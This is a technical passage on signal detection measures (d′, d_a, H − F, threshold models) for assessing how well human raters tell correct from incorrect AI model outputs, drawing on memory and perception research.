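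The rate of spurious differences stayed near 5% for d′ only when the distributions were normal with equal spreads, and for H − F only when they were rectangular. For A′, the rate did not stay near 5% under any distribution. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ gave a spurious difference in at least 98% of experiments, so nearly every replication would have reached the same false conclusion.

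The choice between these indices can matter even though they correlate highly with one another. Levi and colleagues compare substituting one for another to replacing means with medians in a t test. Means and medians are also highly correlated, but the test would no longer be valid. A high correlation across people can coexist with a small shift that affects everyone in the same direction, and a t test on a large sample is designed to detect such a shift.

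For normal distributions, the rate for d_a generally stayed near 5%, whether or not the spreads were equal. But it reached about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition. Calculating d_a requires an estimate of each person's slope, which is imprecise when there are few trials. The rate also usually exceeded 5% for rectangular distributions, as one would expect, since d_a assumes normal distributions.

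### An experiment that changed only the criterion

Simulations can prove that an index fails under certain assumptions, but not that real people meet those assumptions. In a second study, Levi and colleagues therefore tested 1,485 people online and analysed data from 960 of them. Each person studied two lists of 63 words. After each list, they rated 126 test words, half old and half new, on a scale from 1 to 6. Before one test, the instructions said that probably fewer than half the words were old and asked people to aim for 30% "old" answers. Before the other, the instructions implied the reverse and asked for 70%. People learned of these targets only after studying the words, so the instructions could not affect how well they had memorized the words.

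People called 40.6% of the words old under the strict instruction and 60% under the lenient one. The average ROC curves from the two tests overlapped, which suggests that sensitivity had stayed the same, and the average zROC slope was 0.80. Levi and colleagues then divided the 960 people at random into experiments of various sizes, repeated the division 5,000 times, and counted how often a t test found a difference in sensitivity:

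| People per experiment | d′ | H − F | A′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13% | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 48 | 24% | 27% | 22% | 6% |
| 96 | 45% | 52% | 42% | 9% |
| 192 | 79% | 86% | 76% | 15% |

The hit rate on its own differed significantly in every experiment. Levi and colleagues call the evidence for d_a "unassailable", which is too strong, because with 192 people d_a produces spurious differences three times as often as it should. They attribute the excess to imprecise slopes, and suggest testing at the 2.5% level with samples of about 100 or collecting more trials per person. A slight real difference in sensitivity between the two tests could also produce the excess, and checking that the average curves overlap is too coarse to rule this out. The 5,000 divisions also reuse the same 960 people, enough for only five separate experiments of 192, so the bottom row is less certain than it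 would be with 5,000 independent experiments.

Despite these reservations, d′ still has an error rate several times higher than that of d_a in the larger experiments. Levi and colleagues had to drop 269 people, or 18% of those tested, who used too few of the six ratings to estimate a slope. These exclusions are a more practical concern for anyone who wants to use d_a with raters of model outputs. Levi and colleagues also had no data on how well d_a detects real differences.

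### Two findings that confidence ratings called into question

Levi and colleagues cite two well-known cases from other fields where researchers mistook a difference in criterion for a difference in accuracy. One is the belief-bias effect, found in experiments where people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. For example, "some reptiles are not pets" is true, but it doesn't follow from "no reptiles are furry" and "some pets are furry." People wrongly accept invalid arguments about 70% of the time when the conclusion is believable and about 10% of the time when it is not. The difference between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, H − F, is also larger for unbelievable conclusions. For about 30 years, psychologists took this as evidence that people reason more accurately about conclusions they doubt, and they built theories to explain why.

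In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit collected confidence ratings in the same task. The ROCs were curved rather than straight, as H − F assumes, and the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions were consistent with a single level of sensitivity. They concluded that people are simply more willing to accept a conclusion they already believe. Similarly, someone rating model outputs may approve a plausible answer without checking the reasoning behind it.

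Critics objected that bent rating curves do not rule out a threshold model. People who are certain of an answer may still vary their ratings, and this alone can bend the curve. In 2018, Dries Trippas, David Kellen and colleagues pooled 22 rating experiments on belief bias with 993 participants. They confirmed that believability has no general effect on sensitivity, although it may have one for some people. They also found no systematic asymmetry in the curves, which means the spreads were about equal. If they are right, d′ computed from ordinary yes/no answers would have been good enough, and the original mistake was using H − F.

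The other finding concerns police lineups, in which a witness can see the photographs all at once or one at a time. In 2011, Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Gary Wells pooled 72 comparisons of the two methods, covering 13,143 witnesses. The ratio of correct to false identifications was 7.72 when photographs were shown one at a time and 5.78 when they were shown together. By 2013, about a third of US police precincts were showing photographs one at a time.

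The ratio H/F is a poor measure of accuracy because it rises as people become stricter. In Condition A it is 5.7 if only a 6 counts as approval and 1.2 if every rating of 2 or higher counts. Witnesses who see photographs one at a time are less willing to pick anyone, which is enough to raise the ratio. Several later studies, with a total of 5,411 witnesses, used ROC curves instead. All found some evidence that the one-at-a-time method made witnesses less accurate, and none found that it made them more accurate.

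The same weakness affects precision, a common measure in machine learning. For a rater, precision is the share of approved outputs that are correct. If correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, it equals H/(H + F), which depends only on the ratio of H to F. Precision falls from 0.68 in Condition A to 0.58 in Condition B, although sensitivity is the same in both.

### When d′ is the right measure

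If the spreads are equal, d′ has two advantages over d_a. It needs only yes/no verdicts, which are quicker to collect than ratings, and it avoids the noise from estimating a slope. In most of the equal-variance simulations by Levi and colleagues, d′ produced fewer spurious differences than d_a.

Short-term memory for colours seems to be such a case. Williams, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, showed 67 students one, three or six coloured circles for half a second. After a one-second gap, one circle reappeared in either its original colour or the opposite one on the colour wheel. The students said whether it had changed and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average zROC slope was 1.06 for three colours and 0.96 for six, close to the value of 1 that equal spreads imply. With one colour, too many students were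 nearly perfect for the slope to be informative. A model comparison that penalized extra parameters favoured equal spreads over unequal ones with one, three and six colours, although the advantage with three was not statistically significant across students.

Williams and colleagues then tested the indices without relying on confidence ratings. Researchers in this field usually estimate how many objects a person remembers with K, the number of objects shown multiplied by H − F. In a preregistered experiment, instructions encouraged some participants to relax if they were too reluctant to answer "same". Their K was about 30% higher than that of the other participants, as if their memory had improved, but d′ did not change. Another experiment with a different number of colours gave the same result.

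So d′ stayed about the same when the criterion changed in memory for colours, but not in memory for words, because the slope was about 1 for colours and 0.8 for words. Williams and colleagues suggest that brief displays of simple, equally important colours lead people to remember them all about equally well. They warn that d′ may not be valid when items appear one after another or when some matter more than others, because memory strength then varies from item to item. Model outputs vary far more than coloured circles do, in length, subject and difficulty, so it isn't safe to assume equal spreads for them.

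Researchers also can't assume that simple visual tasks have equal spreads. *Don't use d′ for visual detection*, a conference abstract covering eleven datasets, reports that the curves are asymmetric when people judge whether a target is present, and that the evidence varies more when it is. It also reports that estimates of d_a from response times were very close to those from confidence ratings. If that held for raters of model outputs, researchers could check the spreads in yes/no studies that recorded response times. But reading a long answer takes much longer than spotting a target, and the reading time would probably obscure the part of the response time that reflects confidence.

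A researcher who has only yes/no verdicts can still reduce the error caused by unequal spreads, because d′ is most trustworthy where raters approve correct outputs about as often as they reject incorrect ones (H close to 1 − F). Condition A's middle cutoff is near that point, and its d′ of 0.90 almost matches the d_a of 0.88. Instructions or payoffs that keep raters near this balance in every condition would help, though people often follow such instructions only partly. A better option is to collect confidence ratings on a subset of outputs and estimate the slope before relying on d′ for the rest. The subset should include outputs from every version of the model, because training could change the spread of either kind of output as well as the distance between them.

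## Fitting the unequal-variance model

A line of algebra shows why the zROC is straight. With the incorrect outputs again at a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, let the correct ones have a mean of m and a spread of σ, so that s = 1/σ. At a criterion k,

z(F) = −k  and  z(H) = (m − k)/σ = s·m − s·k

Replacing −k with z(F) gives the zROC line:

z(H) = s·z(F) + s·m

The equation does not contain the criterion, so strict and lenient cutoffs all give points on the same line. In Condition A, z(F) rises by 2.40 between the strictest cutoff and the most lenient, while z(H) rises by 1.92, so the slope is 1.92/2.40 = 0.80. The intercept, which is the value of z(H) when raters approve half of the incorrect outputs, is also 0.80. At that point, they would approve 79% of the correct outputs. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives the distance between the means, m = 1.

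That distance depends on which spread serves as the unit. It is 1.00 in units of the incorrect spread but 0.80 in units of the correct spread. The index d_a uses a compromise, the root mean square of the two spreads:

d_a = m / √((1 + σ²)/2) = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

With s = 0.8, the factor in front of the bracket is √(2/1.64) = 1.104. Apart from rounding, the bracket is 0.80 at every cutoff in both conditions:

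| Ratings that count as approval | z(F), A | z(H), A | z(F), B | z(H), B | z(H) − 0.8·z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.60 | −0.48 | −0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 5–6 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4–6 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 3–6 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 2–6 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 2.07 | 0.80 |

So d_a is 1.104 × 0.80 = 0.88 throughout. This is √2 times the shortest distance from the origin to the zROC line. d_a equals d′ when the slope is 1, and it has the same value whether correct outputs or errors count as the signal.

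### Maximum-likelihood fitting

Real ratings scatter around the line, so a researcher has to estimate it. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, set out the procedure for people detecting faint images. For Condition A it has five steps:

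1. List the parameters. There are seven: m, σ and the five criteria, k₁ to k₅. The mean and spread for incorrect outputs stay fixed at 0 and 1, because evidence strength has no natural zero or unit.
2. Calculate the probability of each rating, which is the area under the bell curve between two neighbouring criteria. For rating j it is Φ(kⱼ) − Φ(kⱼ₋₁) for incorrect outputs and Φ((kⱼ − m)/σ) − Φ((kⱼ₋₁ − m)/σ) for correct ones. A rating of 5 covers evidence strengths from 1.0 to 1.6, so a correct output gets a 5 with probability Φ(0.48) − Φ(0) = 0.184.
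3. Calculate the log-likelihood. Multiply the count in each of the twelve cells by the logarithm of its probability, then add up the products. The 184 correct outputs rated 5 contribute 184 × ln(0.184), or about −311.
4. Choose starting values. A rough line through the z scores gives s and m, and each −z(F) gives a criterion.
5. Let an optimization routine adjust all seven parameters until the log-likelihood stops rising, then compute d_a from the fitted m and σ.

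The criteria must stay in order during the search. Programmers often ensure this by estimating the lowest criterion and the gaps between successive criteria, with the gaps forced to be positive. Repeating the search from several starting points helps avoid settling on a local maximum.

Fitting an ordinary regression line to the z scores is quicker than maximum likelihood and good enough for starting values or a first look. But it treats the horizontal coordinate, z(F), as exact, although z(F) comes from a finite sample just as z(H) does. Regressing z(H) on z(F) therefore tends to give a different slope from regressing z(F) on z(H) and inverting the result. Regression also gives every point equal weight, even though, with 100 incorrect outputs, the standard error of z(F) is about 0.21 at Condition A's strictest cutoff and 0.13 at the middle one. Finally, it ignores the dependence between the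 cumulated points. Maximum likelihood avoids these problems by working with the separate counts.

### Why yes/no verdicts cannot give the slope

Each row of six counts has a fixed total, so five of its counts are free to vary. Condition A's two rows therefore have ten free counts. The model has seven parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom to test it. With k ratings, there are 2(k − 1) free counts and k + 1 parameters, which leaves k − 3 degrees of freedom.

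Yes/no verdicts give only two independent values, H and F, but the model has three parameters (m, σ and one criterion), so any slope fits perfectly. If a researcher had only the strictest point in Condition A, with F = 0.055 and H = 0.316, d_a would be 0.88 with an assumed slope of 0.8, 1.12 with a slope of 1, and 1.34 with a slope of 1.25.

Adding a second training condition solves the problem only if training changed the criterion and nothing else. Under that assumption, the middle cutoffs of Conditions A and B give two points, or four numbers, and the line through the points has a slope of 0.80. If training could also have changed the two distributions, the model has six parameters, which four numbers cannot determine. The researcher would then have to assume that training changed only the criterion, which is what the study was meant to test.

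*A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* estimates unequal spreads from many people's yes/no answers by adding assumptions about how sensitivity and criteria vary across the population. In simulations, the model performed well when samples were large and people's sensitivity was unrelated to their criteria. Raters of model outputs may well violate the second condition, since someone who checks answers carefully could be both more sensitive and stricter.

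### Testing whether the spreads are equal

The equal-variance model is the special case with s = 1, so a researcher can fit both models to the same counts and see how much the extra parameter improves the fit. For Condition A, the best equal-variance fit has a d′ of 0.88, but its probabilities are wrong at the ends of the scale. It predicts a rating of 6 for 77 incorrect outputs and 292 correct ones, but the raters gave a 6 to 55 incorrect outputs and 316 correct ones.

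The likelihood-ratio test takes twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the spreads are equal, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) use the same log-likelihoods but penalize extra parameters. AIC charges 2 for each parameter, and BIC charges the logarithm of the number of observations. The table compares Condition A with a smaller data set that has the same proportions:

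| | 1,000 outputs of each kind | 100 outputs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 25.3 | 2.5 |
| AIC advantage of unequal spreads | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| BIC advantage of unequal spreads | 17.7 | −2.8 |

With 1,000 outputs of each kind, all three measures clearly support unequal spreads. With 100, the slope is still 0.8, but the test is not significant, AIC is almost the same for both models, and BIC supports equal spreads. A non-significant result in a small study is therefore a poor reason to go back to d′. The standard error of the slope is about 0.04 in the larger data set and 0.11 in the smaller one, which gives the smaller one a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.0.

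An individual rater's data are usually sparser still. A single empty cell does little harm because it adds nothing to the log-likelihood. But if a rater gives every incorrect output one of two neighbouring ratings and spreads the correct outputs over the whole scale, the likelihood can keep rising as s falls towards zero, and the search then never converges. Miyoshi and colleagues added a small constant to every cell to stabilize their fits but still had to drop 23 people whose fits failed. Fitting a hierarchical model, which estimates all the raters together and pulls extreme slopes towards the group average, is usually better than discarding raters.

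These tests also assume independent judgments. If 20 raters each judge the same 100 outputs, their judgments are not independent, because one deceptive answer can fool many raters. The standard errors are then too small, and the tests overstate the evidence.

### Slopes in people's ratings

A slope of about 0.80 is typical of word recognition but not of every task. *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) cites slopes of about 0.6 for detecting brain tumours, about 1 for recognizing odours and above 1 for information retrieval.

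Even memory research has exceptions that nobody has fully explained. Studies of police lineups and of short-term memory for striped patterns found more variable evidence for new items than for old ones, with slopes of 1.1 to 1.3 for the patterns. In *Greater target or lure variability?*, Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by testing memory for faces and words after long and very short study lists. Old items had the wider spread every time, so neither the material nor the length of the delay accounted for the exceptions. Most participants in the long-list experiment made 768 judgments about faces and 768 about words, because estimating a stable slope for each person takes many trials. Few people who rate model outputs will judge that many in each training condition.

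In visual detection, evidence varies more when a target is present. Miyoshi and colleagues measured this difference in eleven datasets with 1,152 people. On average, the spread of evidence was 1.52 times as wide with a target as without one. The average d′ was 1.85, which is 29% higher than the d_a of 1.43 from confidence ratings. The gap between d′ and d_a was widest for people with strict criteria, as the unequal-variance model predicts for a slope below 1.

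In theory, d′ can also be 0 even when a rater has real sensitivity. In one of their examples, the target-present distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a d_a of 0.39. For a rater with a criterion of −1, z(H) and z(F) both equal 1, so d′ is 0.

Some of the 29% may not be an error in d′. Miyoshi and colleagues note that confidence often carries less information about accuracy than signal detection theory predicts, which lowers d_a but does not affect d′.

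Response times gave d_a values similar to those from confidence ratings for detection but too low for memory, perhaps because people sometimes reach the right answer after a long search. Response times could also underestimate d_a when raters check a model's output.

### Pooling easy and hard outputs

The simplest reading of a slope below 1 is that evidence varies more for correct outputs. Some correct answers are easy to confirm, such as a date that appears in the passage, while others depend on a long argument that few raters can follow. But pooling items can also produce a slope other than 1, even when each item alone would have given a slope of 1.

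*Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects* (Pratte, Rouder and Morey, 2010) gives an example in which half the studied words are easy (d′ = 3) and half are hard (d′ = 1). Each kind has the same spread as the new words, but in the pooled data the studied words seem to have 1.39 times the spread of the new ones, which gives a slope of 0.72.

They then tested whether pooling explains the slopes in real memory data. Ninety-seven students each studied 240 words and rated 480, and a hierarchical model estimated separate effects for each person and each word. The estimated spread for studied words was 1.36, compared with 1.26 when the analysis ignored differences between people and words. It would have fallen towards 1 if pooling were the explanation. Words varied about as much in strength when they were new as when they had been studied, so pooling had widened both distributions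 by similar amounts. Pooling did make the 95% interval for sensitivity too narrow. The interval was 0.05 wide in the fully pooled analysis and 0.28 wide in the hierarchical one.

This result is good evidence about word memory but may not apply to model outputs. In a memory experiment, the same word is old for some people and new for others, which helps balance the two sets. An output is either correct or incorrect for everyone, so the correct and incorrect sets contain different items, and difficulty may vary more in one set than in the other. In the data sets that Miyoshi and colleagues analysed, the spread estimates were relatively large in two experiments that varied the difficulty from trial to trial.

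Suppose half of a model's errors are subtle, with a mean evidence strength 0.5 below that of correct outputs, and half are glaring, with a mean 2.0 below. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The pooled errors have a standard deviation of 1.25, so the slope is about 1.25 and d_a is about 1.1. If training then removes all the glaring errors, the slope returns to 1 and d_a falls to 0.5, even though raters' ability to spot each kind of error hasn't changed.

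That fall correctly shows that raters now have more trouble telling this model's correct answers from its errors, but it does not show that the raters have become less discerning. To separate the two, researchers need several raters for each output and a hierarchical model that allows for differences between outputs, or at least separate results for easy and hard tasks.

### Noisy criteria

Variation in the criteria, which lowers measured sensitivity, also affects the slope. If v is the standard deviation of that variation, in units of the incorrect spread, Benjamin and colleagues show that the slope becomes

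√(1 + v²) / √(σ² + v²)

With equal spreads (σ = 1), the slope is 1 however noisy the criteria are, so this kind of noise cannot produce a slope of 0.8 by itself. When the spreads differ, the noise moves the slope towards 1, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. With Condition A's distributions and v = 0.5, the slope would rise from 0.80 to 0.83 and d_a would fall from 0.88 to 0.81. With v = 1, the slope would be 0.88 and d_a would be 0.66.

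To measure criterion noise, Benjamin and colleagues showed 19 students sets of one, two or four words, either all old or all new. Averaging over more words should reduce the variation in memory evidence but not the variation in a criterion applied once to the whole set. A model with criterion noise gave the best fit for 16 students. However, larger sets should also bring the slope closer to 1, because criterion noise makes up a greater share of the total variation. Instead, the slope estimated by the standard model fell from 0.78 for single words to 0.62 for sets of four.

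In *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2012), Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed these data, ran a new kind of experiment and concluded that criterion noise was very small. Benjamin disputed their assumptions in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013), including that ranking tasks are free of bias. Kellen and colleagues replied with further analyses the same year. The size of criterion noise in memory tests is therefore too uncertain to use in correcting a slope.

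Pooling outputs from different tasks could also add criterion noise. For example, a rater may require more evidence to approve a proof than to approve a summary. The pooled slope would then be closer to 1 than the slope for either task, and d_a would be lower. If one training condition included a wider mix of tasks than another, its raters could appear less sensitive even if they were equally sensitive on each task.

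### Can ratings reveal the spreads?

All these readings use the slope to infer the spread of evidence strength. Rouder, Pratte and Morey (2010), in *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent*, argue that no ROC curve can reveal that spread. Their argument, which goes back to James Egan, is that the curve depends only on the order of the items' evidence strengths. Stretching the evidence scale unevenly changes the spreads but leaves every item on the same side of every criterion, so the curve stays the same.

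Suppose we replace every evidence strength x in condition A with eˣ and transform the criteria the same way. The cutoff at 1.0 moves to 2.72, and the raters still approve 159 incorrect outputs and 500 correct ones. All five ROC points stay where they were, so the zROC still has a slope of 0.8, but the ratio of the two spreads is now 0.19. Rouder and colleagues also give an example in which new items have the wider spread even though the slope is 0.8. The slope equals the ratio of spreads only on a scale where both distributions are normal, and we can never use ratings to show that people weigh evidence on that scale.

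In *A direct test of the unequal-variance signal detection model of recognition memory*, Mickes, Wixted and Wais (2007) tried to measure the spreads directly. They asked people to rate the strength of their memory for each word on a 20-point or 99-point scale, then computed the standard deviations of the ratings. In the 20-point experiment, the ratio of the new-word to the old-word standard deviation was 0.826, close to the group zROC slope of 0.833. The two estimates also agreed fairly well for individual people.

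Rouder and colleagues object that this method replaces one untestable assumption with another, because it treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 14 to 15. They also simulated people who all had the same memory distributions, and the two estimates still had an average correlation of 0.77 because they came from the same ratings. The agreement between the estimates across individuals is therefore weak evidence.

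It doesn't explain why the averages match. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, reply that the normal model predicted the match in advance, whereas other distributions fit the ROC about as well but don't give matching ratios. When they set the parameters of the rival equal-variance model from the ratings, it predicted a slope of 0.751 instead of the observed 0.833. Rouder and colleagues can remove the mismatch only by adding the assumption that the rating criteria are unevenly spaced. The normal model is therefore the simpler account of these data, but this doesn't show that memory strength is normally distributed, because the comparison still relies on the rating steps being roughly even.

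In *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, Dobbins (2023) challenges the unequal-variance account. If noisier evidence for old words caused the asymmetry, people with more asymmetric curves should have done worse on a second memory test, but in two experiments they did not. Dobbins attributes the asymmetry to all-or-none recollection of some words, a process assumed by a different family of models.

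The dispute over latent spreads matters less for comparing raters than for drawing conclusions about outputs of mixed difficulty. The measure d_a depends only on the slope and intercept of the zROC, so stretching the evidence scale leaves it unchanged. However, if the slope rises from 0.8 to 1 after training, a researcher can report that the curve has changed shape, but not that correct outputs have become more uniform in how convincing they seem.

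Rouder and colleagues suggest asking instead whether one ROC curve lies above another at every false-alarm rate. This comparison needs no assumption about the distributions. Two zROC lines with different slopes always cross, so a researcher should check whether they cross within the range of criteria that raters use.

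## Threshold and mixture models: when raters either find the error or do not

The models so far all treat evidence as graded, but when raters check a proof, it often isn't. A rater who notices a division by zero knows that the proof fails, while one who notices nothing may have learned very little. Threshold models describe such judgments with a few discrete states instead of two bell curves. If these models are right, d′ and d_a are both based on the wrong ROC curve.

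### The two-high-threshold model

In the two-high-threshold model, a rater is either certain that an output is correct, certain that it is incorrect, or unsure. Let D_c be the share of correct outputs that the rater recognizes as correct, and D_i the share of incorrect outputs that the rater recognizes as incorrect. An unsure rater guesses, approving with probability g. Then

H = D_c + (1 − D_c)·g

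F = (1 − D_i)·g

The thresholds are "high" because a rater who is certain is never wrong. For example, a correct output can never make the rater certain that it is wrong. The guessing rate g serves as the criterion, and *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* points out that people can adjust it to the base rates.

Substituting g = F/(1 − D_i) into the first equation gives

H = D_c + F·(1 − D_c)/(1 − D_i)

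This is a straight line from (0, D_c) to (1 − D_i, 1). If D_c and D_i are both 0.35, the line has a slope of 1 and H − F is 0.35 at every guessing rate, so H − F is the right index in this case.

The model can hold even when the underlying evidence is continuous. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* describes a version in which two thresholds divide memory strength, which may be continuous, into three states, and all strengths within a state feel the same.

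### Finding a decisive error

For code and proofs, the natural case is one in which raters can find a decisive error but can never fully confirm that an output is correct. Then D_c is 0, and the model needs only the share D of incorrect outputs in which the rater finds an error:

H = g and F = (1 − D)·g

With D = 0.4, a rater who approves every output in which they find no error (g = 1) approves all the correct outputs and 60% of the incorrect ones. A more suspicious rater also rejects some outputs in which they find no error. The curve therefore runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1), then along the top edge to (1, 1).

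The area under the ROC curve is 0.70. Given one random correct output and one random incorrect output, the rater has found the error 40% of the time and ranks the pair correctly. The other 60% of the time, the rater has not found the error and ranks the pair correctly by chance half the time, so the total is 0.40 + 0.30.

| Guessing rate g | F | H | d′ | H − F | F/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
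| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The rater finds the same errors in every row, yet d′ almost triples as the rater becomes more lenient. Only the ratio of F to H stays fixed, at 1 − D. That makes it exactly the right measure for a rater who either finds the error or does not, although it was a poor one for police lineups.

The asymmetry is the reverse of the usual one in recognition memory because the decisive evidence comes from the other class. The slope of the zROC between the top and bottom rows is about 2.3, whereas it is typically about 0.8 for word recognition. People sometimes vividly recollect studying an old word, but nobody recollects studying a new one, so the curve from a threshold model of memory starts partway up the left edge of the graph. A decisive error can only occur in an incorrect output, so the found-the-error curve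 ends partway along the top edge. Miyoshi and colleagues found that evidence varies more when a visual target is present, which is consistent with this pattern if raters treat an error as the target.

This prediction comes from the model rather than from data on people who rate AI outputs, and it could easily fail for other tasks. A rater who checks a date against a passage can confirm a right answer as decisively as they can refute a wrong one. If raters could confirm 40% of correct answers but could not refute any incorrect ones, the curve would run from (0, 0.4) to (1, 1), with the same area of 0.70 and the asymmetry familiar from memory research.

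A memory experiment by Arndt and Reder closely resembles error-finding because the judgment depended on a single detail. People had to distinguish nouns they had studied from the same nouns with the singular and plural switched, and a threshold model described the resulting ROC curve accurately.

Raters also see errors that are not there. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) revived an older low-threshold model that allows for this, after a debate limited to high thresholds. Suppose raters see an error in 40% of incorrect outputs and in 10% of correct ones. The curve then has two straight pieces, from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.9) and on to (1, 1), and the area under it falls to 0.65.

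Memory can also produce this kind of false certainty. *Sometimes memory misleads* presents evidence that some recognition errors come from misleading memory signals, whereas a high-threshold model treats every error as a guess. Its experiments put the confidence ratings before the yes/no answers as well as after them, because people who rate their confidence after answering might base it on how quickly they answered.

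### Why a curved rating ROC is not enough

Confidence-rating ROCs from memory experiments are almost always curved, and for decades psychologists took this as evidence against threshold models. That inference fails if people who are certain still vary their ratings, as critics argued in the belief-bias debate.

Suppose raters with D = 0.4 use a six-point scale like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
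|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No error found | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |

The four strictest cutoffs still lie on the straight line, from (0.09, 0.15) to (0.45, 0.75). The most lenient is at (0.66, 0.90), well to the right of the line, because raters gave a 2 to some outputs in which they had found an error. The points trace a bend even though only two states of mind produced the ratings. With more variation in how raters use the scale, the bend becomes smoother and looks much like a signal detection curve.

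A bent rating ROC curve counts against a threshold model only if there is reason to believe that raters who are certain always use the end of the scale. A practice phase and clear labels ("1 = I found a definite error") would make that more plausible.

### Curves from yes/no answers

Yes/no answers avoid the problem because a rater who is certain has only one answer to give. Bröder and Schütz (2009), in *Recognition ROCs are curvilinear – or are they?*, ran three memory experiments in which the share of old words in the test was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The five points from each experiment formed a straight line, as the two-high-threshold model predicts. They also surveyed 59 earlier experiments and argued that these gave no clear reason to reject the model.

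Chad Dube and Caren Rotello replied in 2012 that most of those earlier curves had only two points, and two points can't show whether a curve is bent. Among curves with at least three points, the unequal-variance model fit much better. It also generally fit better in their own two experiments, in which they changed what people believed about the share of old words.

According to McAdoo, Key and Gronlund's *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, Kellen, Klauer and Bröder countered in 2013 that such comparisons do not account for the models' flexibility. The unequal-variance model and the two-high-threshold model have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally, but the unequal-variance model can fit a wider range of yes/no data, including random noise. Kellen and colleagues instead used a penalty based on how well each model could fit every result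 the experiment might have produced.

With that penalty, some version of the threshold model gave the best account for about 90% of 186 people. Many of these people's data were too sparse to tell the models apart, and in such cases the penalty favours the simplest model. Among the 49 people whose data required a more complex model, the full two-high-threshold model was best for 67%. No model was clearly best for data pooled across people. Threshold models therefore remain viable on the yes/no evidence, but which model is judged best depends heavily on how strongly flexibility should be penalised.

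### What happens to the errors that raters miss

Another test does not depend on the shape of the curve. Under a threshold model, a rater who has not found the error in an output knows nothing about it, and conspicuousness affects only the chance of finding it. The ratings of missed errors should therefore have the same distribution whether the errors were conspicuous or subtle, a property called conditional independence. Under signal detection theory, a missed conspicuous error still tends to leave the rater with weaker evidence that the output is correct than a missed subtle one does.

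A researcher could plant both subtle and conspicuous errors in the same set of outputs. The raters in the table above would give a 6 to 27% of the incorrect outputs they approve (rate 4 or higher), whichever kind of error was present. If signal detection raters used Condition A's cutoffs, and the mean evidence strength were 0.5 lower for conspicuous errors than for subtle ones, they would give a 6 to 18% of the approved outputs with subtle errors and 11% of those with conspicuous errors. Detecting that difference reliably would require about 450 approved outputs with each kind of error.

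Mixing the two kinds in one session matters because, if raters instead had more time in one session than in another, those who found nothing after the longer search would have good reason to be more confident that there was no error. Their ratings would change even if they only ever found the error or did not.

Jordan Province and Jeffrey Rouder applied this test to word memory in 2012, varying how often people studied each word, and the results favoured discrete states. Kellen and Klauer reached the same conclusion in 2015 from nine published experiments, by looking only at studied words that people had called new. This approach needs fewer auxiliary assumptions than fitting whole curves, according to a University of Basel summary of their paper. But Chen, Starns and Rotello reported a violation of conditional independence the same year.

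Kellen and Klauer's earlier experiments, by contrast, had seemed to be evidence against threshold models. In 2014, they asked people to rank one studied word and two or three new ones by how likely each was to have been studied. Under a high-threshold model, people who fail to rank the studied word first are guessing, so their chance of ranking it second should not depend on how well they learned it. In fact, they ranked well-learned words second more often, which suggests graded memory. The low-threshold model later fit these rankings about as well as signal detection theory did, so the results rule out fewer threshold models than they first seemed to.

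McAdoo and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the materials. Their participants studied 100 words, half of them once and half three times, then rated test words from 1 ("sure new") to 6 ("sure old"). In one experiment with 90 students, the new words were close associates of the studied ones, such as "bow" for "arrow". In another with 85 students, they were nearly unrelated, such as "thief". The measure was how often people who wrongly called a studied word new gave it a 1 or 2 and not a 3:

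| New words | Studied once | Studied three times |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 67% | 61% |
| Nearly unrelated | 68% | 67% |

With related words, people were less sure that the well-learned words were new, as graded evidence predicts. With unrelated words, their confidence did not detectably differ. McAdoo and colleagues conclude that people use graded information when the task requires it and otherwise settle for all-or-none judgments.

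That idea is attractive for rating AI outputs, where a crude check might be enough for obviously bad answers but not for polished ones. The evidence for it is still thin, because a significant result in one experiment and a null result in another do not establish that the effect differs between them. The task with related words was also harder, so difficulty could explain the contrast just as well as similarity could.

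### Models that combine states and graded evidence

A rater who finds no decisive error may still have a hunch. The dual-process model includes both the threshold and a graded signal that represents this hunch. In memory research, the threshold part is recollection and the graded part is familiarity. In a standard example, someone sees a man on a bus who looks familiar, then suddenly remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

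For a rater who finds a decisive error in a share D of incorrect outputs, and otherwise relies on evidence with equal spreads and a distance d between the means,

H = Φ(d − k) and F = (1 − D)·Φ(−k)

The curve is bent, but it reaches the top edge before the right-hand corner, as the found-the-error line does. If d is 0, the hunches don't help and the curve becomes a straight line again.

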